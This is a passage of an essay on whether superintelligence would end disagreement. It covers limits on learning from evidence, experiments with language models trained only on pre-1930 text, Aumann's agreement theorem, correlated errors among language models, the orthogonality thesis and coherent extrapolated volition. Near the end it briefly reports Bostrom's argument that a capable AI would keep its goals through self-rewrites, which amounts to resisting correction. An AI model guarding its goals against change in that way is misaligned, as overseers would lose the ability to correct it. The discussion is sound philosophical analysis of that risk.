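In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) applied this sort of limit to self-improvement. An AI needs to predict well to do almost anything else well, so he asked how a reasoner that uses Bayes's rule could predict better. He found four ways: compute the update more accurately, compute it faster, start from a better prior, or get better data.

He argued that an AI can't go far by rewriting itself to improve its accuracy, speed or prior. Its calculations can't be more accurate than perfect, its hardware limits its speed, and it has no data to guide it in choosing a better prior. Only data has no upper limit, and the AI has to interact with the outside world to get it. If data and hardware also become harder to acquire as the AI improves, its growth could slow from exponential to a constant pace.

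Suppose someone tosses a bent coin ten times and gets seven heads. If they had no idea beforehand how bent it was, they should estimate the chance of heads at about 67 per cent, give or take 13 percentage points. A student with a calculator can work that out, and a superintelligence with the same prior and the same ten tosses would get the same answer. A thousand tosses would reduce the margin to about 1.5 points.

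But in most problems, unlike the coin example, people have not already reached the best possible answer. Scientists usually work with two or three hypotheses and have never thought of most of the others. Benthall's reasoner has its full list of hypotheses from the start, so his model leaves out thinking of a new hypothesis, the improvement that mattered most in Einstein's case. The model also doesn't measure how far people are from the best possible answers. Benthall did not consider the argument decisive. It does show that there is a limit to what can be concluded from a given body of evidence, and Yudkowsky agreed.

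A real AI could also gather more evidence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considered how much this would help in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He suggested that economists should talk about the "marginal returns to intelligence", as they do about land or labour, and he listed what limits those returns. Experiments on cells and animals take time that no one can shorten. Some data don't exist. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and Amodei doubted that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Some systems are chaotic, people and their laws hinder some actions, and others are physically impossible.

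Amodei expected AI to eventually find ways around many of these limits. It might, for instance, learn from cells in a dish what had previously required live animals. He guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. His forecast has laboratories doing far more useful experiments, so AI would still need experimental evidence.

### Could an AI from 1911 discover relativity?

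Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a language model only on what people knew up to 1911 to see whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He made the proposal in New Delhi in February 2026, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article by the Chinese journalist 张 (2026) that draws on a report by Philip Ball in *Nature*.

The independent researcher Michael Hla has tried something close to this. His model, Machina Mirabilis or GPT-1900, learned only from text written before 1900. Hla gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift and described some observations that physicists of the time could have made, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the light quanta Einstein proposed in 1905.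 But it mostly failed, and it reportedly tended to imitate the phrases of old physics books without understanding how the phenomena were connected.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned) and was trained on text that ends in 1930. It raises Hassabis's question but reports tests on an easier task, writing programs in a language invented decades after the model's cutoff. Given a few examples and a hundred attempts at each problem, models of this kind solve only very short ones. In one case the model saw a function that moves every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and wrote the function that undoes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. The results improve slowly as the models get bigger.

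Keeping later information out of such a model is difficult because old books can have modern introductions and archives contain dating errors. Talkie contains some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) filtered their text more strictly to build TypewriterLM, and even restricted the answers in its later training to words from the historical source passages. Such leaks would make a success hard to trust, but they don't explain the failures, because having the answer in the training text would have made the task easier.

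The models' weakness at least partly explains them. Luo and colleagues gave several models a standard set of school science questions. Most of the questions have four possible answers, so guessing gets about 25 per cent right.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
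| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of the questions are unfair to a model that has never heard of modern inventions. Even so, Talkie does no better than chance on the harder school questions, so it was never going to discover general relativity, and its failure is almost no evidence about what a superintelligence could do with the same books. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) adds that Talkie is worse than leading models at staying coherent through a long conversation, which matters because Einstein worked on the problem for eight years.

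TypewriterLM is limited by more than its size, since the modern model in the table is smaller and much better. Scanned text is full of errors, and Levine and colleagues found that, for the same computing power, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old books performs only 30 per cent as well as one trained on human transcriptions. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of historical text, enough for a model about as good as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would allow a much better test, though it would still be far below the best AI of 2026.

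Talkie was nevertheless trained on 260 billion tokens, far more text than Einstein could have read. A person who read 300 words a minute for twelve hours a day would read about four billion words in fifty years, roughly a fiftieth as much. Yudkowsky could fairly cite this as evidence that the model makes poor use of its data.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Google DeepMind researcher Zahavy (2026) argues that the problem is more fundamental than model size. He distinguishes abduction, which invents an explanation for something surprising, from deduction, which draws conclusions from premises, and induction, which finds general patterns in data. He thinks a language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but could not come up with those assumptions. His main reason is that Newton's theory produced almost no errors to learn from. Experiments had confirmed to about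 one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors might simply have added the planet to account for the drift.

According to Zahavy, Einstein made the leap by imagining how it would feel to fall, and a model with no experience of a physical world cannot do that. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains that Zahavy thinks language models can perform an ordinary kind of abduction, the kind a doctor uses to match symptoms to a known disease, but cannot invent a cause that no one has yet put into words. He thinks AIs that can act inside realistic simulations might learn to invent such causes.

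An experiment gives some support to part of this claim. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave an AI model the orbits of many imaginary planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned a good deal about the orbits, but instead of finding the one law behind them, it reportedly produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. It had all the evidence it needed, so the failure was due to the model itself.

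Zahavy's claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the leap is stronger than the evidence supports. Einstein could work from a contradiction between Newton's instantaneous gravity and a theory in which nothing outruns light, and Zahavy himself thinks an AI could spot such a contradiction. In May 2026, an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. It built on ideas already in the literature, but Mullainathan sees real conceptual progress in the result because the AI introduced small new abstractions.

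If Zahavy is right about the history, it also supports Yudkowsky's argument. Einstein arrived at general relativity when almost no observations required it, so a better thinker might find other true theories in evidence that people already have. But an AI that passed Hassabis's test would not have shown that a mind can do without evidence. It would have matched Einstein using the same evidence, and it would have had a head start, because by 1911 he had already published the idea that acceleration mimics gravity.

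### Why mathematics is different

Thought alone can settle questions in some fields, including mathematics, where AI has made its most spectacular progress. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis without any new data about the world. This conjecture from 1859 is about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. According to the conjecture, the infinitely many places where the function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on a single line. Computers had checked more than ten trillion of these places without finding an exception, but that could not settle the question because infinitely many remained.

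The invariant subspace problem, open for decades, followed in December. The question is whether every transformation in a large class, acting on an infinite-dimensional space, must keep some smaller part of that space within itself. Anthropic's five-page paper, which names its model Claude as the author, builds a transformation that does not, so the answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

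In both cases the answer already followed from the axioms of mathematics. People lacked only the proof, which a better reasoner could supply. Reasoning can reduce this kind of uncertainty no matter how long it has lasted, and a superintelligence might remove a great deal of it. Much of engineering and theoretical physics also consists of working out what known laws imply, so the benefits would extend well beyond mathematics.

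Physicists also have to find out which laws are true, and they cannot do that by checking for consistency alone. In the 1850s, Riemann helped show that space need not obey Euclid's geometry. Curved geometries are as consistent as flat ones, and a mathematician can prove theorems about all of them without learning which one describes physical space.

Sometimes experiments can't decide between two theories because both make the same predictions. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. To explain this result, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects shrink slightly as they move through it, as Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts. Einstein's special relativity of 1905 did without the ether. Lorentz's finished theory made the same predictions as Einstein's,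 so physicists chose Einstein's for its simplicity. A superintelligence might judge simplicity better, but it could not confirm its choice by measurement.

Measurements could decide between theories of gravity under which the falling apple was equally probable. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory that was consistent and agreed with special relativity. It predicted that the Sun does not bend starlight. Newton's theory, if light falls as matter does, predicts a bend of 0.87 arcseconds for light that grazes the Sun (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). General relativity predicts 1.75. Suppose astronomers measure 1.75 with a typical error of 0.3. That reading is about 70 times more probable under Einstein's theory than under Newton's, and more than 20 million times more probable than under Nordström's.

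Mercury's orbit already favoured Einstein, whose equations explained its extra drift of 43 arcseconds per century without assuming an undiscovered planet. A superintelligence would probably have seen the importance of that drift long before anyone else, but only because astronomers had spent generations recording Mercury's position. It could also have written down all three theories, worked out that they predicted different amounts of bending for starlight near the Sun, and told astronomers exactly where to point their telescopes, but it would still have had to wait for an eclipse to find out which prediction was right.

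## Would perfectly rational minds have to agree about the facts?

Two astronomers who measure the same eclipse photographs will probably agree about how far the Sun bends starlight. For superintelligence to end disagreement about facts, any two sufficiently good reasoners would also have to agree, even if they had seen different evidence or started with different opinions. Mathematicians have studied whether this is true of reasoners who follow Bayes's rule and never make a mistake. If even these reasoners can go on disagreeing, greater intelligence alone will not make everyone agree.

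### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, the game theorist Robert Aumann (1976) proved that two people who have the same prior and update by Bayes's rule must assign the same probability to an event if their probabilities for it are common knowledge between them. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two people have quite different evidence and neither reveals it.

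The short proof starts with all the situations that are compatible with what is common knowledge between Alice and Bob. Alice's private evidence may differ between these situations, but her estimate is the same in all of them, say 70 per cent, because it is itself common knowledge. The average over all the situations is therefore also 70 per cent. By the same reasoning, Bob's estimate must equal the average over the same situations under the same prior, so the two estimates are equal.

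An example from Aumann's paper shows why common knowledge matters. Someone draws one of four equally likely cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Alice and Bob each give the probability that it is either the 1 or the 4. Alice has learned whether the card is in the lower pair (1 or 2) or the upper pair (3 or 4). Bob has learned only whether it is the 4. The card is in fact the 1, so Alice has two possible cards left and gives 1/2, while Bob has three and gives 1/3. Each can work out the other's number, but Bob can't be sure that Alice knows his, because if the card were the 3, she would not know whether he was at 1/3 or at 1.

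Alice and Bob now announce their estimates in turn. Alice says 1/2. Bob learns nothing from this, because she would say 1/2 whichever card it was. Bob says 1/3, which rules out the 4, but Alice had already ruled it out. Alice then says 1/2 again, and Bob can now rule out the 3. If she had been considering the 3 and the 4, his announcement would have left her with only the 3, and her estimate would have dropped to 0. Bob therefore changes his estimate to 1/2.

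They now agree, but they are still uncertain. The correct answer is yes, but neither can tell the 1 from the 2. Sharing all their evidence would not help, because nothing either has seen distinguishes those two cards.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such an exchange of estimates always ends in agreement if each person's evidence can take only finitely many forms. But the two people may repeat the same conflicting estimates for many rounds first, and the estimate they settle on may differ from the one they would reach by pooling their evidence. A LessWrong review of the paper, also called *We Can't Disagree Forever*, gives a simple example of the second problem. Alice and Bob each roll a die in private and estimate the chance that the two results match. Both say one in six, whatever they rolled, so they agree immediately and learn nothing.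 If Alice told Bob what she rolled, he would know whether the results match.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also showed that such cases are rare in a mathematical sense. If the dice are very slightly uneven, each roll leads to a slightly different estimate, so the estimate reveals the roll. This works only if people state their estimates precisely enough to tell 16.6 per cent from 16.7. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) gives a more robust condition under which people who agree are also accurate. Roughly, each person's information has to be worth less to someone who already has the other's. The dice don't meet this condition, since one roll is useless without the other.

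### How much talk does agreement take?

Honest people might still disagree because the conversation would take too long. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, began with that conjecture and ended up proving something close to the opposite. For two people with a common prior to come within *ε* of each other with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, the number of messages they need is at most of the order of

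*1 / (δε²)*

For their estimates to come within 10 percentage points of each other with 90 per cent probability, two perfectly rational minds need about 1,000 messages, times some constant, and each message can be as short as two bits. The number of messages does not depend on how much they know, so two minds that have each read a different library need no more messages than two people who have each read a different page.

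The reason is that a Bayesian's estimate can't keep moving by large amounts. As long as the two are far apart, some message will surprise its listener and move an estimate by roughly *ε*. Each such move uses up part of the uncertainty the listener started with. For an estimate between 0 and 1, the squares of the moves add up to at most 1 on average, so there can be only about 1/*ε*² moves of that size.

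Working out what to say is much harder. Aaronson designed a procedure that lets reasoners with limited computing power imitate this conversation, but its running time grows exponentially with 1/(*δ*³*ε*⁶). For the tolerances above, that expression equals a billion, so no computer could run the procedure. He expected better versions to be possible. The amount of communication needed also depends on what the two have to agree about. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that if they tell each other only which action they think is best, reaching agreement can take arbitrarily many bits, even in problems that a better-designed exchange would settle quickly.

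A society has more than two members and more than one question to settle. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, proved a lower bound for *N* agents who have to agree on *M* quantities. In the worst case, whatever method they use and however much computing power they have, they must exchange at least on the order of

*M · N² · log(1/ε)*

bits. Nayebi was thinking of humans and AIs agreeing on objectives, but the mathematics applies to estimates of any quantity between 0 and 1. For 1,000 agents, 100 questions and a tolerance of one part in a thousand, the formula gives about a billion bits. That would be a great deal of talk for a parliament, but it is only about 125 megabytes, which computers can exchange in seconds. This bound alone would not stop a society of superintelligent machines from agreeing.

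*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), a later version of the work, describes a more serious obstacle for agents whose priors differ. For methods in which the agents first construct a common prior and no single bit changes anyone's beliefs too sharply, the number of bits they must exchange in the worst case also grows with the number of possible states of the world multiplied by the distance between the priors. A hundred independent yes-or-no facts make about 10³⁰ possible states, so even two agents with moderately different priors might have to exchange more bits than all the world's computers can store. But this bound is for the hardest cases, and most real questions have structure that reduces the communication needed.

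Nayebi also proved an upper bound without assuming a common prior. The agents exchange messages until their beliefs could have come from a common prior, and then continue as Aaronson's agents would. It is hard to see how this could help two people who have seen exactly the same evidence, know each other's priors and still disagree, since neither could tell the other anything new.

### Can honest people disagree?

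Aaronson uses a result of Robin Hanson's to illustrate how strange agreement between Bayesians would look. Suppose Bob gives a 5 per cent chance that anyone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him that she gives it 90 per cent. If they share a prior and each knows that the other is rational, Alice should expect Bob to move to 90 per cent on average, not to 10 or 15. He might end up at 85 or 95, depending on what else he knows, but she can't predict whether his estimate will be higher or lower than hers.

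Human conversations don't work like this. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Hanson and his fellow economist Tyler Cowen concluded that most disagreements are dishonest, in the sense that people break a standard to which they hold everyone else, usually without noticing. In a passage that Econlib quotes, they point out that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows. Someone who hears it and doesn't adjust their own view is ignoring evidence. Cowen and Hanson suggested that people do this because their priors include the belief that they reason better than others. Yet they disapprove when others favour themselves in this way.

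Aumann was more lenient and thought that people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic bias, such as ignoring unpleasant information. Such a suspicion can be both sincere and correct.

Alice might defend her disagreement with Bob by saying that they have different priors. Hanson replied that if she would have had Bob's prior given different genes or a different upbringing, she needs some reason to think that the process that gave her a prior worked better in her case than in his. Aaronson answered that Alice can calculate what she would believe with Bob's prior without having any reason to adopt it. In his view, having different priors is a large part of what makes them different people. He also found it hard to say what could determine one correct prior for every possible mind, since neither human genes nor our laws of physics could do so for minds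 with other genes or under other laws.

Hanson's question is a practical one for AIs. If two AIs differ only because their training started from different random numbers, neither has any reason to prefer its own prior, so his argument is strong. If they differ because one company used better data, the AI with the better data has a good reason to keep its prior. The two AIs would then have to settle which data were better, and their different priors might lead them to disagree about that too.

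### When shared evidence brings opinions together

Different priors would matter less if enough evidence always outweighed them. In *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962), the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that this happens for two people if neither gives zero probability to anything the other gives a positive probability. If they then receive the same endless stream of evidence, each should be certain that their forecasts of everything still to come will converge.

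Suppose three people watch someone toss a bent coin 1,000 times and see 700 heads. The first began with a uniform prior, under which every possible bias is equally probable. Statisticians write this prior as Beta(1,1). The second was convinced that the coin favoured heads and began with Beta(10,1), which is like starting with a uniform prior and then seeing nine heads in a row. With any Beta prior, the estimated chance of heads is (heads + *a*) / (tosses + *a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the two numbers in the brackets. The third began with a uniform prior over biases up to 0.5 and gave zero probability to anything higher.

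| Prior | Estimate before any tosses | Estimate after 700 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.700 |
| Beta(10,1) | 0.909 | 0.702 |
| Uniform up to 0.5, nothing above | 0.25 | 0.499 |

The first two started far apart and now almost agree. The third has moved as far as the prior allows, and more tosses cannot raise the estimate above 0.5.

The theorem sets no limit on how long agreement can take. Someone with a Beta(10000,1) prior satisfies its condition but would still estimate 0.97 after the same thousand tosses. At the same rate of heads, it would take about 290,000 tosses to bring that estimate down to 0.71. That many coin tosses are feasible, but nobody can rerun a financial crisis or the first encounter with a superintelligence. The theorem also covers only forecasts, so two physicists could forever give different odds to Lorentz's ether theory and Einstein's relativity,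 because both theories predict the same measurements.

Shared evidence can even increase disagreement between rational people. Suppose two inspectors both think a pump has a 50 per cent chance of being faulty. Its warning light comes on only for faulty pumps if it is wired correctly, and only for sound pumps if its wires are crossed. One inspector is 90 per cent sure that the wiring is correct, and the other is 90 per cent sure that the wires are crossed. When the light comes on, both apply Bayes's rule correctly, and the first inspector's probability of a fault rises to 90 per cent while the second's falls to 10.

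More evidence, such as a look at the wiring, would settle this case. But in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, the philosophers Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart (2021) showed that ideal reasoners can polarize even when they share an endless stream of evidence. Polarization is ruled out only if their priors satisfy Blackwell and Dubins's condition, and Bayes's rule does not require that.

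### Can a prior be wrong?

An obvious remedy is to rule nothing out. Solomonoff induction tries to do this for computable hypotheses, though it favours simpler ones. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued about this approach in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). Both expected artificial general intelligence this century. Muehlhauser wanted to build an AI on computable approximations of Solomonoff induction, but Goertzel had already called the preference for simple hypotheses an assumption and "an act of faith". Goertzel also suspected that extrasensory perception is real and thought parapsychologists had already gathered solid data on it. Both men accepted the same theorem of probability but disagreed about how far it could guide reasoning about the real world.

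Even people who accept the preference for simplicity have to choose a programming language to measure it in. This choice does limited harm to prediction, because changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can do unlimited harm to an agent that has to act. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns in Solomonoff's way and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward.

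Leike and Hutter chose a language that makes one hypothesis very probable: the world behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain policy, but if the agent ever departs from it, it will never receive a reward again. The policy could be to do nothing at all. Suppose the hypothesis has a probability of 99 per cent and rewards run from 0 to 1. Departing from the policy is then worth less than 0.01, so AIXI will follow the policy for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. During that time, the hypothesis and its normal rivals predict the same observations, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observations never make the hypothesis less probable relative to those rivals.

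Two such agents with different priors could each become excellent at predicting what they saw and still disagree forever about what would happen if they behaved differently. An agent can find out by exploring. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter warn that an agent that explores enough to be sure of finding out may have to do things it believes are extremely dangerous. They regard their bad languages as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory mathematical definition of a natural one.

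Gordon Belot (2013) raised a different objection in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" means pride). Suppose a Bayesian called Carol is observing an endless sequence of zeros and ones and wants to know whether the ones will ever stop. She gives some probability to every way in which they could stop, so a long enough run of zeros will make her 90 per cent sure that they have. A prankster who knows her prior could wait for that moment, insert a one, and keep doing this forever, so that she would be badly misled infinitely many times. Yet the mathematics requires her to be certain that she will converge on the truth, so she must give such sequences a total probability of zero, even though they are typical in a standard topological sense.

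Defenders of Bayesian learning can answer that the same prankster would defeat any method that could ever be convinced by a run of zeros. They can add that topologically typical sequences are very odd, because the proportion of ones in them never settles down, whereas in a series of fair coin tosses it settles at one half with probability 1. These replies make it doubtful that nature often behaves like the prankster. They do not remove Belot's complaint about overconfidence, because a convergence theorem describes how sure the reasoner must be of success without independently guaranteeing it.

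Some priors are still better than others. Aaronson rejects the idea of a single correct prior, but he points out that if all priors were equally rational, the word "rational" would mean nothing, because people could justify almost any belief by choosing a suitable prior. People can criticize a prior for ruling things out without a reason or for favouring its owner, and they can check how well it predicted the results. The uniform prior gave 700 heads in 1,000 tosses a probability of about 1 in 1,000, while the prior that excluded any bias above 0.5 gave it about 1 in 10⁴⁰. An onlooker who had taken both priors seriously would now drop the second. Its owner, who is certain that no coin favours heads, would call the result an astonishing coincidence, without breaking Bayes's rule.

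### What agreement among machines is worth

Agreement among many superintelligent AIs would be weaker evidence for a claim if they could all be wrong for the same reason, though people might take it as proof. The LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives an example. A coin lands on one side 90 per cent of the time, and nobody knows which side. Two people each see one toss and report that the coin probably favours heads. If they saw different tosses, the probability that it does is 99 per cent. If they saw the same toss, the second report adds no information and the probability is 90 per cent. If there is an even chance that they saw the same toss or different ones, the probability is 94 per cent.

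The difference grows with more witnesses. Suppose five AIs each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80 per cent of the time, and all five say yes to a question for which yes and no were equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent, the odds that yes is correct are 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. Now suppose that on half of all questions the five repeat one shared source, which is also right 80 per cent of the time. The odds fall to about 5.6 to 1. If a hundred such AIs all say yes, the odds fall further, to 4 to 1, because a hundred independent AIs would almost never be unanimous, so their unanimity is a sign that they are repeating the source.

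Language models share many of their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random picks among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when different companies had built them. Some of this overlap may come from the questions themselves. A few wrong options are tempting to anyone, and if the official answer is mistaken, good models will agree on an answer that the test marks as wrong.

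Liwei Jiang and colleagues found similar uniformity on a task with no correct answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers were versions of "time is a river", and most of the rest were versions of "time is a weaver". The models came from different companies, but they had learned from much of the same text, and developers often train new models on the output of older ones.

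Newer models have since overtaken those tested in both studies, and a superintelligence might find and correct errors that its predecessors shared. But it would need some way to notice them, and asking other AIs with the same training would not help much. The common prior that Aumann's theorem assumes can itself be a source of shared error. If an AI's prior ruled out any coin biased towards heads, a million copies of it would see 700 heads in 1,000 tosses and agree that the chance of heads was 0.499.

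## Would a superintelligence end disagreement about values?

Aumann's theorem is about what rational people believe, not what they want. But the early singularitarians expected superintelligence to settle moral questions too, and Yudkowsky still thought in 2001 that a superintelligent mind would probably be "super-ethical". On this view, a sufficiently intelligent mind would find the right values much as it would find the right answer to a sum.

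### Why a realist might expect agreement

The expectation that a superintelligence would end disagreement about values rests on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. If "slavery is wrong" is such a claim, the people who denied it were mistaken, and better reasoners should make fewer such mistakes.

The philosopher Derek Parfit made the most careful modern case for this hope in *On What Matters* (2011). He argued that the best versions of three rival ethical traditions lead to the same principles. The first tells people to follow principles that everyone could rationally will, the second those whose general acceptance would make things go best, and the third those that nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit compared their supporters to climbers going up the same mountain from different sides. He also thought that people would come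 to have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He acknowledged that if they still disagreed deeply under those conditions, it would be hard to maintain that human beings can recognize moral truths at all.

Philosophers have not reached agreement, but a realist can attribute this to human limitations. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom speculated that the human brain may be badly suited to philosophy, so that even the most celebrated philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, quotes this passage as a reason for optimism, then argues that it is a weak one.

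Even if moral realism is true, that would not guarantee agreement about values, because a superintelligence might never find the moral truth, or might find it and not care about it.

### Minds that no argument would move

Yudkowsky himself gave up the idea that intelligence leads to goodness. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he called it a huge philosophical blunder that he had made at sixteen. It had led him to think he only needed to build a powerful self-improving machine and "wave it cheerily on its way". He did not admit there was a problem until he was twenty.

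Yudkowsky argued in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) that for any argument, some possible mind would reject it. A mind is a physical system, so accepting a conclusion is a physical event, such as a transistor going to +3 volts. An engineer could build an almost identical mind with one extra part that sets that transistor to −3 volts at the same moment, and this second mind would reject the conclusion. Yudkowsky concluded that "compulsion is not a property of arguments; it is a property of minds".

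The same is true of arguments in science. The observer whose prior ruled out a coin biased towards heads would never come to believe in that bias, however many tosses they saw. A realist can accept Yudkowsky's argument without giving up realism, because the sky is blue even if some possible mind will never believe it. But a realist who accepts the argument can't assume that every mind that understood a moral truth would believe it.

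The singularitarian hope is weaker still because self-improvement would tend to correct a machine's arithmetic but not its morality. A machine that made mistakes in arithmetic could not design a working bridge or a better version of itself, but one that disregarded morality could design both.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned this line of thought into the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a superintelligence could excel at all of these while wanting only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

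The thesis draws support from David Hume's view that a belief cannot move anyone to act unless they also have a desire. If Hume is right, an AI could learn that counting sand is pointless and carry on counting. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume is wrong and some beliefs do motivate on their own. An AI might have a stronger desire that outweighs those beliefs, or might be excellent at planning and never form them. The thesis could also hold if there are objective moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, because an AI could lack the ability to understand them and still be very powerful.

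Bostrom's paper also contains an answer to Yudkowsky's 1998 argument that a mind which lost an arbitrary goal in a redesign would never get it back. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its later versions still have that goal, so a capable AI would have a reason to protect even an arbitrary goal whenever it rewrote itself.

The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. It refutes the claim that every superintelligence must be good, but it leaves open whether the ones people build are likely to be good. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) relies on this open question to defend a modest version of the hope that they will be.

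Petersen starts from the fact that nobody can write out a complicated goal in code. Even "make paperclips" leaves it unclear whether staples count, or clips too flimsy to hold paper. A superintelligence would have to learn what its goal was, and he thinks it would do this by looking for the most coherent combination of beliefs and aims. Coherence has to extend over time. He gives the example of an imaginary woman called Hortense, who cares about pain except when it will happen on a future Tuesday. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. But she knows she will care about the pain once Tuesday comes, so she has to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. A coherent planner would not make plans that its later self would resist.

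Software that can copy and rewrite itself has no sharp line between its later selves and its descendants. Petersen argues that such an AI would also see no sharp line between its own goals and its designers' goals, or between its designers' goals and everyone else's. Looking for coherence among all these goals would amount to moral reasoning.

Petersen put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, partly because an AI with a simple enough goal would not have to learn that goal. Even that estimate looks too high. An AI could learn exactly what its designers intended and not adopt it as its own aim, just as a daughter may understand that her parents raised her to be a dentist and become a drummer without any incoherence. Petersen also mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a Caligula who wants to maximize suffering and is completely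 consistent.

### What would people want if they knew more?

If intelligence does not supply good values, someone has to choose them, and people disagree about which values are good. Yudkowsky did not want programmers to make that choice for everyone, so in 2004 he proposed having the AI work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.

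He introduced it with the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Someone who hands Fred box A has followed his instructions without helping him, because Fred would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

The AI would begin with a detailed model of each person's mind and correct the false beliefs in it, as with the boxes. It would then work out what the person would choose after thinking longer and more clearly. Next it would consider what kind of person they wished to be. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified by his decision if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. The AI would also model how people would influence one another as they learned and argued together, since nobody forms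 their values alone. Finally, it would compare the results and look for wishes that many people share. People's wishes about the method itself would count too, so the AI could replace the method.

Yudkowsky did not assume that people's extrapolated wishes would agree. He proposed three measures of how far the AI could rely on them. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, "muddle" is how much they contradict each other, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain them to the person's present self. Under his proposal, a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled wish held by 60 per cent.

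Preventing something would also take less agreement than making it happen. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

The AI would leave options open and wait where humanity's wishes depended on decisions that people had not yet made. If the whole calculation became too chaotic, it would set the problem aside and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely. Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

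This is very different from the belief that a superintelligence would find one right answer that everyone would accept. Yudkowsky thought such an answer probably didn't exist, though he believed his method would find it if it did. He was also unsure of the method. Within two days of writing the essay, he had decided that the first version should perhaps leave out the rules about how much agreement the AI needed, because they might make the programmers' early choices too hard to undo. He meant the AI to start by asking humanity what to build next.

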